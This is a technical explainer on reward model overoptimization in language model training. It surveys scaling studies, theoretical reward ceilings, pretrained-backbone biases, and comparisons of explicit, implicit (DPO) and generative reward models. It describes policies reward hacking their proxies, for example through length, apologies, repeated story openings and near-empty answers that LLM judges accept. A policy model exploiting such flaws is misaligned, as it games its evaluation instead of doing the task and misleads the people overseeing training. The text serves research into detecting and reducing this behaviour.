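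A lookup table needs data on every possible response, whereas a linear head with 4,096 features needs only training pairs that vary in 4,096 directions. If the true reward is linear in those features, accurate weights give accurate score differences even for responses unlike any in the data, as long as their features stay within a similar range. Held-out preference pairs can't confirm that either condition holds for an optimized policy, because they come from the same source as the training data. In the length example, the two responses in every held-out pair would differ by two words.

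## Model size, preference data and the pretrained backbone

Making a reward model smaller is a crude way to restrict it, and in most experiments so far, small reward models have been more prone to overoptimization than large ones trained on the same comparisons. A network with fewer parameters can represent fewer functions, so the small models should have done better if simple rewards were safer to optimize.

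### Fitting the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimization precisely takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models, which were GPT-3 models with a scalar head and between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

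Two short formulas fit the results. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and set the gold reward of that policy to zero. Then

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the curve bends down. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty in the earlier sections. Gao and colleagues fitted both coefficients separately for the two methods. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and its predictions held when they then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

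The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. That gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

Gold reward returns to its starting level of zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta d^*$. Gold reward declines more slowly after this peak, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

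Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Best-of-n then reaches its peak gold reward of 1 at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak reward and moves the peak to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples, so a developer using best-of-n would never see the decline.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$ under both methods. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy, so the larger proxies' advantage came entirely from their smaller $\beta$. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL. It only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

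These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$, the pick was an answer about potholes. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold reward can also be wrong.

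### Why the smaller proxies did worse

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to two kinds of error. The milder kind is random noise. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, selecting high proxy scores partly selects lucky noise. When both parts are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true reward of a response is its proxy score multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

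If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. This noise slows improvement but can't reverse it, because the true reward still rises whenever the proxy does. The true reward declines only if errors grow as the policy leaves the training distribution, as in the length example. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to such errors, so they interpret its decrease with model size as greater robustness.

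This is evidence against the idea that simpler is safer, at least when simpler means fewer parameters. Shrinking the network raised the class error, and any reduction in finite-sample error was too small to make up for it. A rule against positive weights on padding removes a particular set of wrong rewards, but a limit on parameter count isn't targeted in this way. Cutting a network from 3 billion parameters to 3 million may remove its ability to tell a correct answer from a fluent one while leaving its ability to measure length intact.

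Commenting on leogao's forum post about the study, a reader suggested simplifying the proxy beyond the point of best fit, as one would to prevent overfitting. The reply was that regularization probably helps a lot but fails if the simplest generalization of the training set is a bad one. The apology example is such a case, since counting apologies is simpler than judging facts.

The size comparison has two confounds. The larger GPT-3 models had learned more during pretraining, so they differed from the small ones in knowledge as well as capacity. A 3-billion-parameter proxy also probably shares more errors with a 6-billion-parameter gold model from the same family than a tiny proxy does, which would make the larger proxy look better than it is.

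With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons lowered the loss more than repeating old ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

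Fresh data can also arrive during optimization. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times, each round covers a distance of only $d/k$. Adding up $k$ rounds of the reinforcement learning formula gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

so retraining adds $\beta d \log k$, and it helps most when the proxy extrapolates badly. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that distances add up.

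Gao et al. (2022) suspected that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and the amount of data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this. If that were true in general, a new architecture could reduce overoptimization only by predicting held-out preferences better.

### Larger judges and larger policies

A more recent experiment contradicts that suspicion but confirms the benefit of size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges, which are language models that read two stories and write which is better. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the labels of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Each judge then compared pairs of stories written by a policy, which learned to make the preferred story in each pair more likely. The gold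 judge rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess.

When judges gave their verdict without reasoning first, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. In a fit across all the runs, doubling the judge's size corresponded to a gain of about 136 Elo points, or winning 69% of comparisons. The trend was less regular among judges that reasoned first, and the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion one.

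The judges' accuracy predicted these outcomes poorly. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better. The gold ratings also missed at least one obvious fault. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a non-reasoning judge of the same size, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint opened with the same line.

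Other evidence on size is mixed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that going from 13 to 70 billion parameters made a reward model better at picking the best of 16 responses, but that policies trained with reinforcement learning on the improved reward models gained surprisingly little. In *WorldPM* (2025), reward models got steadily better at spotting deceptive features as data and model size grew, but their agreement with subjective preferences showed no such trend. *HARVE* (2026) compares eight scalar reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs in which one response had been altered to exploit a reward model. The largest did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit. The models also differed in backbone and training data, so the comparison only shows that size doesn't guarantee robustness.

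In two studies, larger policies exploited a proxy's errors at about the same rate as smaller ones. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against a weak AI grader. A panel of stronger models gave the larger policies higher marks, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three.

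Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when the judge reasoned before judging. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, and a larger policy may move further with each step.

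### How much reward a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, for 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on growing portions of this set, starting with two prompts and 600 comparisons. For each proxy, they then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any $n$.

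The peak for the smallest proxy followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Formulas based on $\sqrt M$ and $M$ fitted much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. A formula based on $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, and slightly better with noise added to the labels. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better than $\log M$ in every test with noise-free labels.

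The difference matters for anyone planning to collect more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase. To get the same improvement again, a developer would need 150 million comparisons under the $\log M$ formula and about 1.2 billion under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula.

Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model with a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Someone labels $M$ pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. A policy must then pick a relevant response while staying within $K$ nats of a base policy that doesn't depend on the rewards. Let $\Delta$ be the expected reward of its pick, minus $\mu$.

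The KL budget gives the first limit on $\Delta$. For any quantity $f$ and any two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_P[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb E_Q[e^f]$$

Take $P$ as the outcomes under the optimized policy, $Q$ as those under the base policy, and $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the pick and $t$ is any positive number. The base policy picks without regard to reward, so under $Q$ the reward is just a normal draw and the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

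$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Gold reward can therefore grow no faster than the square root of KL, the quantity Gao and colleagues used to measure distance.

The data give the second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response, and its expected reward stays at $\mu$. So $\Delta$ can't exceed the expected value of $Z$, the largest amount by which any relevant, compared response beats $\mu$, or zero if none does. On average, at most $2pM$ compared responses are relevant. For a single response, $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ averages $g = \exp(t^2\sigma^2/2)$. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

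$$e^{t\,\mathbb E[Z]} \le \mathbb E[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,g$$

Since $g$ is at least 1, the right side is at most $g$ times $1+2pM$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$ as before gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both limits apply at once:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The derivation does not depend on how the labels become scores, so within this model the ceiling holds for every training method. With $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$, about 600 compared responses are relevant to a prompt. The ceiling stops rising at $\log 601 \approx 6.4$ nats, where it is about $3.6\sigma$. Best-of-n reaches 6.4 nats with about 1,600 samples. Doubling the data raises the maximum height of the ceiling to $3.8\sigma$.

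Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can reach a constant fraction of the ceiling if $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. In the example, $p\sqrt{2M}$ is only 0.77, so the formula still gives an upper limit, but the result doesn't guarantee that any set of comparisons can get near it.

Past 6.4 nats the ceiling is flat, but in practice gold reward often falls. A proxy that gave every unfamiliar response the average score $\mu$ would also level off. Real reward models score some unfamiliar responses far too high, and the theorem does not limit the damage from those errors.

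The independence assumption matters most for architecture. In the theoretical model, learning that a response is good gives no information about a paraphrase of it. A real reward model links the two through shared features, and the experiment depended on such links because none of the 128 test prompts appeared in training. The theory represents all of this with $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts. Since $p$ appears only in the product $pM$, making it ten times larger has the same effect as using ten times the data, and would raise the ceiling in the example from $3.6\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$.

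An architecture with the right links could do better than that. If the true reward is linear in known features, as in the previous section, the data ceiling no longer applies. The model cannot represent wrong links, such as one between apologies and quality.

### The backbone as a prior

Most of the links come from pretraining. Fine-tuning on preferences is short, so the backbone's existing features tend to determine the reward wherever the comparisons leave it undetermined.

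The apology example shows how this can happen without any change to the data or the head. Facts and apologies rose together in its training pairs, so a linear head trained from zero weighted them equally. If the backbone represents apologies on twice the scale, one apology changes its feature by 2 and one fact changes its feature by 1. Gradient descent then raises the apology weight twice as fast, and that weight multiplies a feature twice as large, so an apology counts four times as much as a fact. At the same fit to the training pairs, the reward is $0.2 \times \text{facts} + 0.8 \times \text{apologies}$. The response with six apologies and no facts scores 4.8, and the good answer with four facts and one apology scores 1.6. If the backbone represents facts on the larger scale instead, the scores are 1.2 and 3.4, and the exploit disappears.

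In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied what real reward models do when preference data provide little guidance. They tested ten open models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. With each model, they scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They call this method exhaustive token search. It requires about 256,000 scores for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for one built on Meta's Llama 3.

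The same developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama to "freedom". Some errors seemed to come more from the preference data than from the backbone. The Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second from the bottom of its vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect this happened because terms for minorities appear so often in rejected responses.

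Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. This suggests that some of the language model's habit of predicting likely words leaks into the reward. Optimization could magnify such a leak. Suppose the learned reward is a sound score $q$ plus $c\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and let $\beta$ again be the KL penalty. The optimal policy from the first section becomes

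$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}\, e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 0.05$, the exponent is 1.5, so a response that was 100 times as likely as an equally good one becomes 1,000 times as likely.

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically. It used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). The researchers gave ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did for the best thing, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The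 differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model.

The same split was already present in the language models before they became reward models, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. Christian and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, and in all 21 pairings Llama leaned toward "Freedom" and Gemma toward "Love". The gap generally widened as the models grew, so a larger backbone does not fix this kind of bias.

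They then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same 77,000 preference pairs and settings. The gap narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps and then stayed constant. In runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. At that point, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from both others.

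Some designs may preserve such biases by deliberately protecting the pretrained features. Christian and colleagues also examined reward models from another group, whose training method protects the backbone's ability to generate text. These models still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Protecting the pretrained features is meant to help a reward model generalize, and may do so, but it also protects any biases in those features. These models also differed from the others in data and training, so the comparison can't confirm that the method caused the gap.

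The study's results concern single words rather than the essays and code that policies produce, and the study did not optimize a policy against any of the reward models it trained. There is separate evidence that the choice of backbone matters in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models that started from a different model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they had top scores on the benchmark. Benchmark scores remained a useful guide to best-of-n performance. A reward model may therefore choose well among a policy's existing responses but still provide a poor training signal.

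Changing the backbone also changes the tokenizer, the pretraining text and usually the size, so none of these results isolates the effect of the reward model's structure. The scaling studies don't isolate it either, because every proxy in Gao and colleagues' and Aouad and colleagues' experiments had the same scalar head, whatever its size or training data. These studies don't test whether reading out the score differently, from the same backbone and comparisons, would give a smaller $\beta$ or a higher ceiling.

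## Scores from a linear head, from token probabilities or from a written verdict

The same language model can produce a score in several ways. An explicit reward model, the kind described so far, applies a linear head to the hidden state of the whole response. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained network than under the reference policy. A generative reward model is asked whether the response is good, and its score is either the probability that it answers "Yes" or a verdict that it writes out. All three can start from the same backbone and learn from the same preference data, so differences between them come closer to isolating the effect of structure than the size comparisons do.

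### Where the implicit reward comes from

The implicit reward follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms of that formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method from 2023, drops this term and replaces $\pi^*$ with a trainable model $\pi_\theta$. It then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to what is left:

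$$r_{\mathrm{im}}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Developers mostly use DPO to get a better policy without reinforcement learning. But the trained model also defines a score for any response, including responses written by other models.

The simplest generative reward model takes as input the prompt, the response and a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Training raises the probability of "Yes" after chosen responses and of "No" after rejected ones.

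### How one training pair changes other scores

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive how a single gradient step on one preference pair changes the score of another response. They update only the last layer, so the hidden states stay fixed.

The explicit case is the simplest. Write $h_c$ and $h_r$ for the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\bar h$ for that of the other response. The loss is $-\log\sigma(w^\top(h_c-h_r))$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $-g\,(h_c-h_r)$, where $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. A step of size $\eta$ therefore adds $\eta g\,(h_c-h_r)$ to the head, and the other response's score changes by

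$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{ex}} = \eta g\;\bar h^\top(h_c - h_r)$$

With a linear head, a response's wording affects its score only through its hidden state. If the backbone represents two responses similarly, training on one changes the score of the other in a similar way, even if they share no tokens.

A generative model works in much the same way. Let $\bar p$, $p_c$ and $p_r$ be its current probabilities of "Yes" for the other, chosen and rejected responses, and take the hidden states at the end of the question. If the model puts all its probability on "Yes" and "No", Razin and colleagues' formula simplifies to

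$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{gen}} \approx 2\eta\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\big[(1-p_c)\,\bar h^\top h_c - p_r\,\bar h^\top h_r\big]$$

Here too, the words of the response matter only through hidden states, because the token being predicted is always "Yes" or "No".

In an implicit model, the tokens being predicted are those of the response itself. The last layer holds a row of weights $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. In a context with hidden state $h$, it gives each token a probability $p(v)$ proportional to $\exp(u_v^\top h)$. A gradient step that makes token $b$ more likely moves $b$'s row toward $h$ and moves every other row away from $h$, in proportion to that token's current probability. The effect on the log probability of token $a$, in another context with hidden state $\bar h$ and probabilities $\bar p(v)$, is proportional to $\rho(a,b)\,\bar h^\top h$, where

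$$\rho(a,b) = \mathbb 1[a=b] - p(a) - \bar p(b) + \sum_v \bar p(v)\,p(v)$$

The score of the whole response changes by the sum of these effects over all pairs of tokens:

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{im}} \approx \eta g\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho(\bar y_k,y_{c,l})\,\bar h_k^\top h_{c,l} - \sum_{k,l}\rho(\bar y_k,y_{r,l})\,\bar h_k^\top h_{r,l}\Big]$$

where $k$ and $l$ number the tokens and each hidden state comes from just before its token. If two tokens match, $\rho$ is never negative, and similar contexts then reinforce each other. If they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, and it is most likely to be so when each token would have been plausible in the other's place. Synonyms often fit that description.

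Suppose a model can answer a question with one of four words, and an annotator prefers "yes" to "no". Suppose also that the backbone represents agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1. The table gives the change in each score after one step, omitting constant factors.

| Answer | Current probability | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 40% | +2 | +0.8 |
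| certainly | 30% | +2 | −0.2 |
| no (rejected) | 20% | −2 | −1.2 |
| nope | 10% | −2 | −0.2 |

The explicit score of "certainly" rises with that of "yes". But the implicit scores of "certainly" and "nope" fall by the same amount, so the implicit model has learned nothing about which of those two is better.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove that more training doesn't break this tie. Their theorem assumes that the backbone is frozen, every training response is one token long, and both types of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. Training uses gradient descent with small enough steps, and the implicit model's reference policy is its own starting point. The test pairs are single tokens that never appeared as responses in training.

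Under these assumptions, both models eventually rank every training pair correctly, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is 50% throughout training. The explicit model eventually gets right at least the test pairs that the max-margin separator gets right. This separator is the shortest weight vector under which every chosen training response scores at least one point higher than the rejected one.

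The proof for the implicit model takes only a few lines. With one-token responses, the hidden state before the response depends only on the prompt, and the normalizing constant cancels out of the difference between two scores. That difference is

$$r_{\mathrm{im}}(x,a) - r_{\mathrm{im}}(x,b) = \beta\,(u_a-u_b)^\top h_x - \beta\,(u_a^0-u_b^0)^\top h_x$$

where $u^0$ are the starting weights. The training loss contains only the rows of tokens that appear in training pairs, so the rows of all other tokens keep their starting values. For two unseen tokens the difference is then exactly zero, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

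The explicit model's guarantee depends entirely on the backbone. In the apology example, the max-margin separator gives facts and apologies equal weight. An explicit model trained on those pairs would therefore overrate every new way of apologizing that the backbone recognizes. Generalizing across wordings helps when the model has learned the right feature, but it gives the policy more ways to exploit the model when the feature is wrong.

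### Rewording, translation and new subjects

Razin and colleagues trained all the weights, including the backbone. Their first experiment used 80 prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". With these wordings, explicit and implicit models both reached an accuracy of 1, even on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit and generative models scored 1, but the implicit models scored about 0.02.

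An accuracy of 0.02 means the implicit models ranked almost every reworded pair backwards. This may be partly because both reworded agreements begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected responses in the training set. Training makes "My" less likely as a first word, which lowers the implicit score of any response that starts with it. Tokens would still be causing the failure, but a different rewording might have produced a less extreme result.

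In the second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One training set had 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons. The other had 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contrasts correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. The researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat responses or translate them into French and Spanish, to change their wording but not their content.

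| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics set | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

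The explicit models did better when familiar kinds of content were reworded, although their scores also fell by almost nine points on reworded chat responses. When models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit models led by ten points. The theory doesn't predict a lead for either type on new subjects, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open.

They also tested whether implicit models are weaker because they have to learn to write good responses, which is often harder than recognizing them. An implicit model does raise the probability of good responses, but a simple construction shows that it can score them correctly without learning to write them. If the model multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, every correct response scores exactly $\delta$ above every incorrect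 one. The total probability of a correct response grows by at most that factor, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$. A model that used to write a correct response once in a billion attempts would still do so less than once in 45,000.

To test this, the researchers trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. On new graphs, the implicit model reached an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit model 0.980. The implicit model produced no correct routes when asked to write one itself. The gap in the chat experiments remained when they trained explicit models on the hidden states of every token, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit score.

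All these figures measure how well a model ranks fixed pairs of responses. Razin and colleagues did not optimize a policy against any of the models, and they caution that accuracy is not the only thing that makes a reward model effective. Optimization does lead a policy to produce familiar content in new words, which favours the explicit form. But it also pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates most, and average accuracy provides little information about those responses.

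They did measure the typical gap between two responses' scores, relative to the overall spread of scores, and found it was larger for explicit models (1.01 against 0.81 on new UltraFeedback pairs). Earlier theory by some of the same researchers links larger gaps to easier reinforcement learning, but a policy that learns faster from a flawed reward may also find its flaws sooner.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

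An implicit reward needs no separate optimization stage. Substituting $r_{\mathrm{im}}$ into the formula for the optimal policy gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \pi_\theta$. The trained model is already the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so if that reward overrates a response, the model produces that response too often.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how the quality of these models' outputs changes as the models move away from the reference policy. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores widens. IPO's loss penalizes any departure from a fixed gap, and SLiC's stops falling once the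 gap is large enough. Instead of a gold reward, they measured quality by the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones in the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then declined. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about equally well, so the data do not distinguish between the two. With looser KL budgets, most runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest.

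The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant, and with IPO it showed almost no decline. Since all the runs used the same readout, the difference between IPO and the other two methods must come from the loss.

Smaller models also relied more on length, which is another case in which reducing capacity made a reward cruder without making it safer. For each trained model, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the implicit reward from the response's length in tokens. Length explained much more of the reward's variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget falls back on the simplest features that fit the data.

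They then added a length penalty to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed how the win rate depended on KL but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. At low KL, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the one trained without it. Length was evidently only one of the features the policy could exploit.

With DPO and SLiC, the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

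Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons leaving the probabilities of responses largely undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, all equally likely at first, and one annotator prefers the first to the second while another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever those two responses are equally likely, whether each has a probability of 50% or each has 1% and the remaining 98% is on the third response, which nobody has judged.

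Unlike an explicit reward, an implicit reward can't shift by a constant for a whole prompt, because probabilities must sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_{\mathrm{im}}(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

If training lowers the scores of both responses in a pair, other responses must gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a small artificial problem where a policy chooses a sequence of actions and the dataset contains a single comparison. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data, while both compared sequences became less likely. In reinforcement learning, the reward model would at least score such a sequence when the policy produced it. DPO in its usual form trains on a fixed dataset, so it never evaluates the policy's current responses.

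A falling probability for the preferred response isn't necessarily a bad sign. In the summarization experiments, win rates improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only later.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves another limitation of a family of losses that includes DPO's and IPO's. If the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, then under mild assumptions, training that brings the policy closer to the ideal on the poor prompts must move it away from the ideal on the others. The loss depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference, and some movement nearly always lowers it. An explicit reward with the standard KL penalty has the same weakness, because the formula for $\pi^*$ reweights the responses to every prompt, including those where the reference policy's probabilities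 were already right. The limitation therefore comes from the training objective and gives no reason to prefer either readout.

Rafailov and colleagues show that implicit rewards can be overoptimized, but they had no explicit reward model to compare against. Neither they nor Razin and colleagues optimized a fresh policy against each type of reward and compared the results.

### Judges that write a verdict

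In the story-writing experiment described earlier, Raychev and colleagues optimized policies against generative judges that either wrote out their reasoning or answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the 32-billion-parameter gold judge more often at every size, but the immediate judges led to better policies in seven of eight matched settings. On average, policies trained with immediate judges peaked 126 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. By the end of the run, they had fallen 60 points from their peak, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

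Reasoning may not be the cause, because the judges were also trained differently. Those that answered immediately learned by imitating the gold verdicts, whereas the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The gold judge also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared biases with the judges that did the same. When a different and larger model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the story from the immediate-verdict setting in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference.

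Generative judges can also accept answers that contain almost nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, received each question with a reference answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched. It kept accepting the policy's responses even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of little more than a phrase announcing that a solution would follow.

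They then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty responses, such as a lone punctuation mark or a generic opening phrase, across five sets of reasoning questions. None of these responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of them, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Rates for individual responses were sometimes much higher. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, accepted one of the ten on 58% of the questions in a high-school mathematics set.

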